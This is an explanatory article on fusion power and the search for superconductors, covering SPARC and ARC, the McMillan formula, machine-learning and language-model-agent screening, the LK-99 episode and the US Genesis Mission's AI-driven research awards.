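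Fuel is another obstacle. A plant that produces one gigawatt of fusion heat for a year burns about 56 kg of tritium, more than the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, and no machine has yet done this on the scale a power station needs.

Building SPARC has taken the five years since a magnet test proved its technology in 2021. NEI Magazine puts Commonwealth Fusion Systems' funding at almost $3 billion by late 2025, and *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (Proctor, 2026) reports a further billion in July 2026. SPARC won't supply electricity, but the company's first power station, ARC, should produce 400 megawatts and join the grid in the early 2030s if everything goes to plan.

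### Why superconductors are hard to predict

Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. Hospital scanners use superconducting magnets cooled by liquid helium to about −269 °C. A room-temperature superconductor would need no such cooling. Daniel Straus, a chemist at Tulane University, tells Chemical Processing that power lines made of it could carry electricity so far that utilities could put nuclear plants "in the middle of nowhere".

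Replacing every wire in the US grid with a superconductor would save at most about 5% of the country's electricity, the share now lost between power stations and customers. Cost also matters, and few cities have followed Essen in Germany, which began running a one-kilometre superconducting cable cooled by liquid nitrogen in 2014.

A superconductor needs more than a high critical temperature to be useful in fusion magnets. SPARC's superconductor works up to about −180 °C, but the company cools it to −253 °C because it carries far more current in a strong field at that temperature. A room-temperature superconductor that failed in strong fields, or was too brittle to make into wire, would be no use for fusion.

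Theory has rarely found new superconductors. According to ECOticias' *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost* (2026), researchers at Aalto University in Finland count more than 7,000 known ones, of which people found only about 20 by prediction. In the best-understood kind, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. A standard formula gives the critical temperature:

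$$T_c \approx \frac{\theta}{1.45}\exp\left(-\frac{1.04\,(1+\lambda)}{\lambda-\mu\,(1+0.62\,\lambda)}\right)$$

Here θ measures how fast the atoms vibrate, λ is how strongly the electrons interact with those vibrations, and μ, usually taken as 0.13, is how strongly the electrons repel one another. Because λ is inside an exponential, a small error in it causes a large error in the temperature.

For the compound YRu₃B₂, for example, a small error in λ causes a large error in the predicted critical temperature. In *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh K. P. and colleagues (2025) measured a critical temperature of 0.81 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), which implies a λ of 0.44. Their quantum calculation gave 0.477, which is 8% too high. With that λ and their θ of 284 kelvin, the formula predicts a critical temperature of about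 1.35 kelvin, two thirds above the measured value. Physicists have no such formula for other families of superconductors, including the one SPARC uses, because they don't agree on what binds the electrons.

Some superconductors went unnoticed because nobody had tested them. Chemists had made magnesium diboride since the 1950s, and laboratory suppliers sold it, but nobody discovered that it superconducts at 39 kelvin until 2001.

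### Two finds near absolute zero

Albu Mustaf and colleagues used machine learning to screen a family of compounds whose atoms form a pattern like a woven Japanese basket. They made detailed calculations for the promising ones, and chemists at Rice University in Texas then melted the ingredients together and measured the results. YRu₃B₂ became a superconductor at 0.81 kelvin, compared with a predicted 3.37, and LuRu₃B₂ at 0.95 kelvin, compared with a predicted 1.88.

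The screening originally passed over LuRu₃B₂ because its calculated vibrations suggested that the crystal might be unstable, but it turned out to superconduct at a higher temperature than the other compound. So the method correctly predicted that one unknown compound would superconduct, but it overestimated both transition temperatures and missed a good, closely related candidate. Both materials superconduct only below the temperature of liquid helium, so they have no obvious practical use. They help test the search, though calculating its success rate would also require knowing how many predictions fail.

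Researchers now use language models in these searches too. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) describes an agent called ElementsClaw, which used a specialised model and screening rules to pick 53 candidates for laboratories to make. For known superconductors, the specialised model often overestimated the temperature at which superconductivity begins, predicting 17.5 kelvin for a molybdenum nitride whose actual value is 12.1.

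Predictions made without experiments can be much less accurate. *AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors via Materials Genome Initiative and High-Throughput Screening* (2025) lists 24 plutonium compounds predicted to superconduct above 50 kelvin. The highest superconducting temperature measured in a plutonium compound is about 18.5 kelvin. Even if the predictions were right, the compounds would be impractical for power lines because plutonium is radioactive and tightly controlled.

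### What LK-99 taught people to check

In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The evidence included a sudden drop in resistance near 104 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. Within days, Sinéad Griffin at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran a computer simulation of LK-99 and found a feature that many superconductors share. Many people took this as support, although Griffin said that her result was not evidence of superconductivity.

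The ingredients were cheap, so laboratories around the world tried the recipe, and within a month they had largely ruled out superconductivity. The samples contained copper sulfide as an impurity. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised 104 °C as the temperature at which copper sulfide changes its structure and its resistance falls sharply. Ordinary magnetism explained the floating. Researchers in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of the compound and found them to be insulators.

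Jain solved the puzzle with a fact from another area of chemistry, which a machine that had read everything could do well. But the simulation had modelled the ideal crystal, and reasoning about that crystal could not have revealed what was in the Korean team's samples. The Rice chemists had better evidence because they measured resistance, magnetism and heat capacity and found that nearly the whole sample was superconducting, so a small impurity could not explain the result.

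### The Genesis Mission

The American government is now testing whether AI can speed up this kind of research. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Chemical Processing describes it as a $5 billion programme across several agencies, while MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the research awards at $293 million. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the mission aims to double America's scientific productivity. The largest of the first 278 projects, at $60 million over three years, is meant to help build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

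In Phase I, teams must demonstrate a workflow that combines AI with experiments and rigorously evaluate whether it speeds up discovery, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Straus's team at Tulane has nine months and $750,000 to do this for superconductors, and could win up to $15 million for a second phase. Its software will search databases for materials that have been made but never tested for superconductivity, as was once the case with magnesium diboride, and the team will make the best candidates. The team hopes to find at least a handful of superconductors by March 2027. Straus says this would compress 10 or 20 years of work into a few months.

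A few new superconductors would not prove that on their own. The team would also need to know how many it would have found by testing materials a chemist picked without AI.

On 8 October the Department of Energy announced 12 larger Phase II awards worth $159 million in total (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One is for a simulated copy of SPARC. The department says the Phase II teams have "already demonstrated what is possible", but it had chosen the first Phase I projects only 11 weeks earlier, so the teams must have relied largely on earlier work. The SPARC team will train fast models that help operators plan the next experiment from the control room, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*.

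Hardly any results have appeared yet. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, the programme's head, Darío Gil, cites simulations of the electricity grid that run 1,000 times faster. He also wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. If he means productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it, which halves every 13 years, AI would have to make researchers about 3.4 times as productive as they would otherwise be (2 × 2^(10/13)).

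### Discovering and building

Much of the improvement in energy over the past 15 years has come from mass-producing existing technology. Silicon solar cells date from 1954, but their price fell by about 90% in the 2010s, mainly because factories grew and improved. The roughly 600 gigawatts of panels installed worldwide in 2024 should produce around 200 times as much electricity each year as ARC would running continuously.

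At the end of 2024, developers in the United States were waiting for permission to connect about 2,300 gigawatts of power plants and batteries to the grid, more than the capacity of all the plants then running. Grid operators have to simulate the effect of each new connection, so Gil's faster simulations could shorten the queue, although the lines still have to be approved and built.

Fusion walls that survive for years, and any superconductor that works without cooling, will require new discoveries. But new materials are slow to come into wide use. Physicists found SPARC's type of superconductor in the late 1980s, and nearly 40 years later only tokamaks much smaller than SPARC have run with magnets made of it. Lithium iron phosphate, which chemists described in 1997, took about 25 years to reach nearly half of the batteries for new electric cars. A material that AI found in 2027 would have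 to get from the laboratory to the factory much faster than either to make much difference before 2050.
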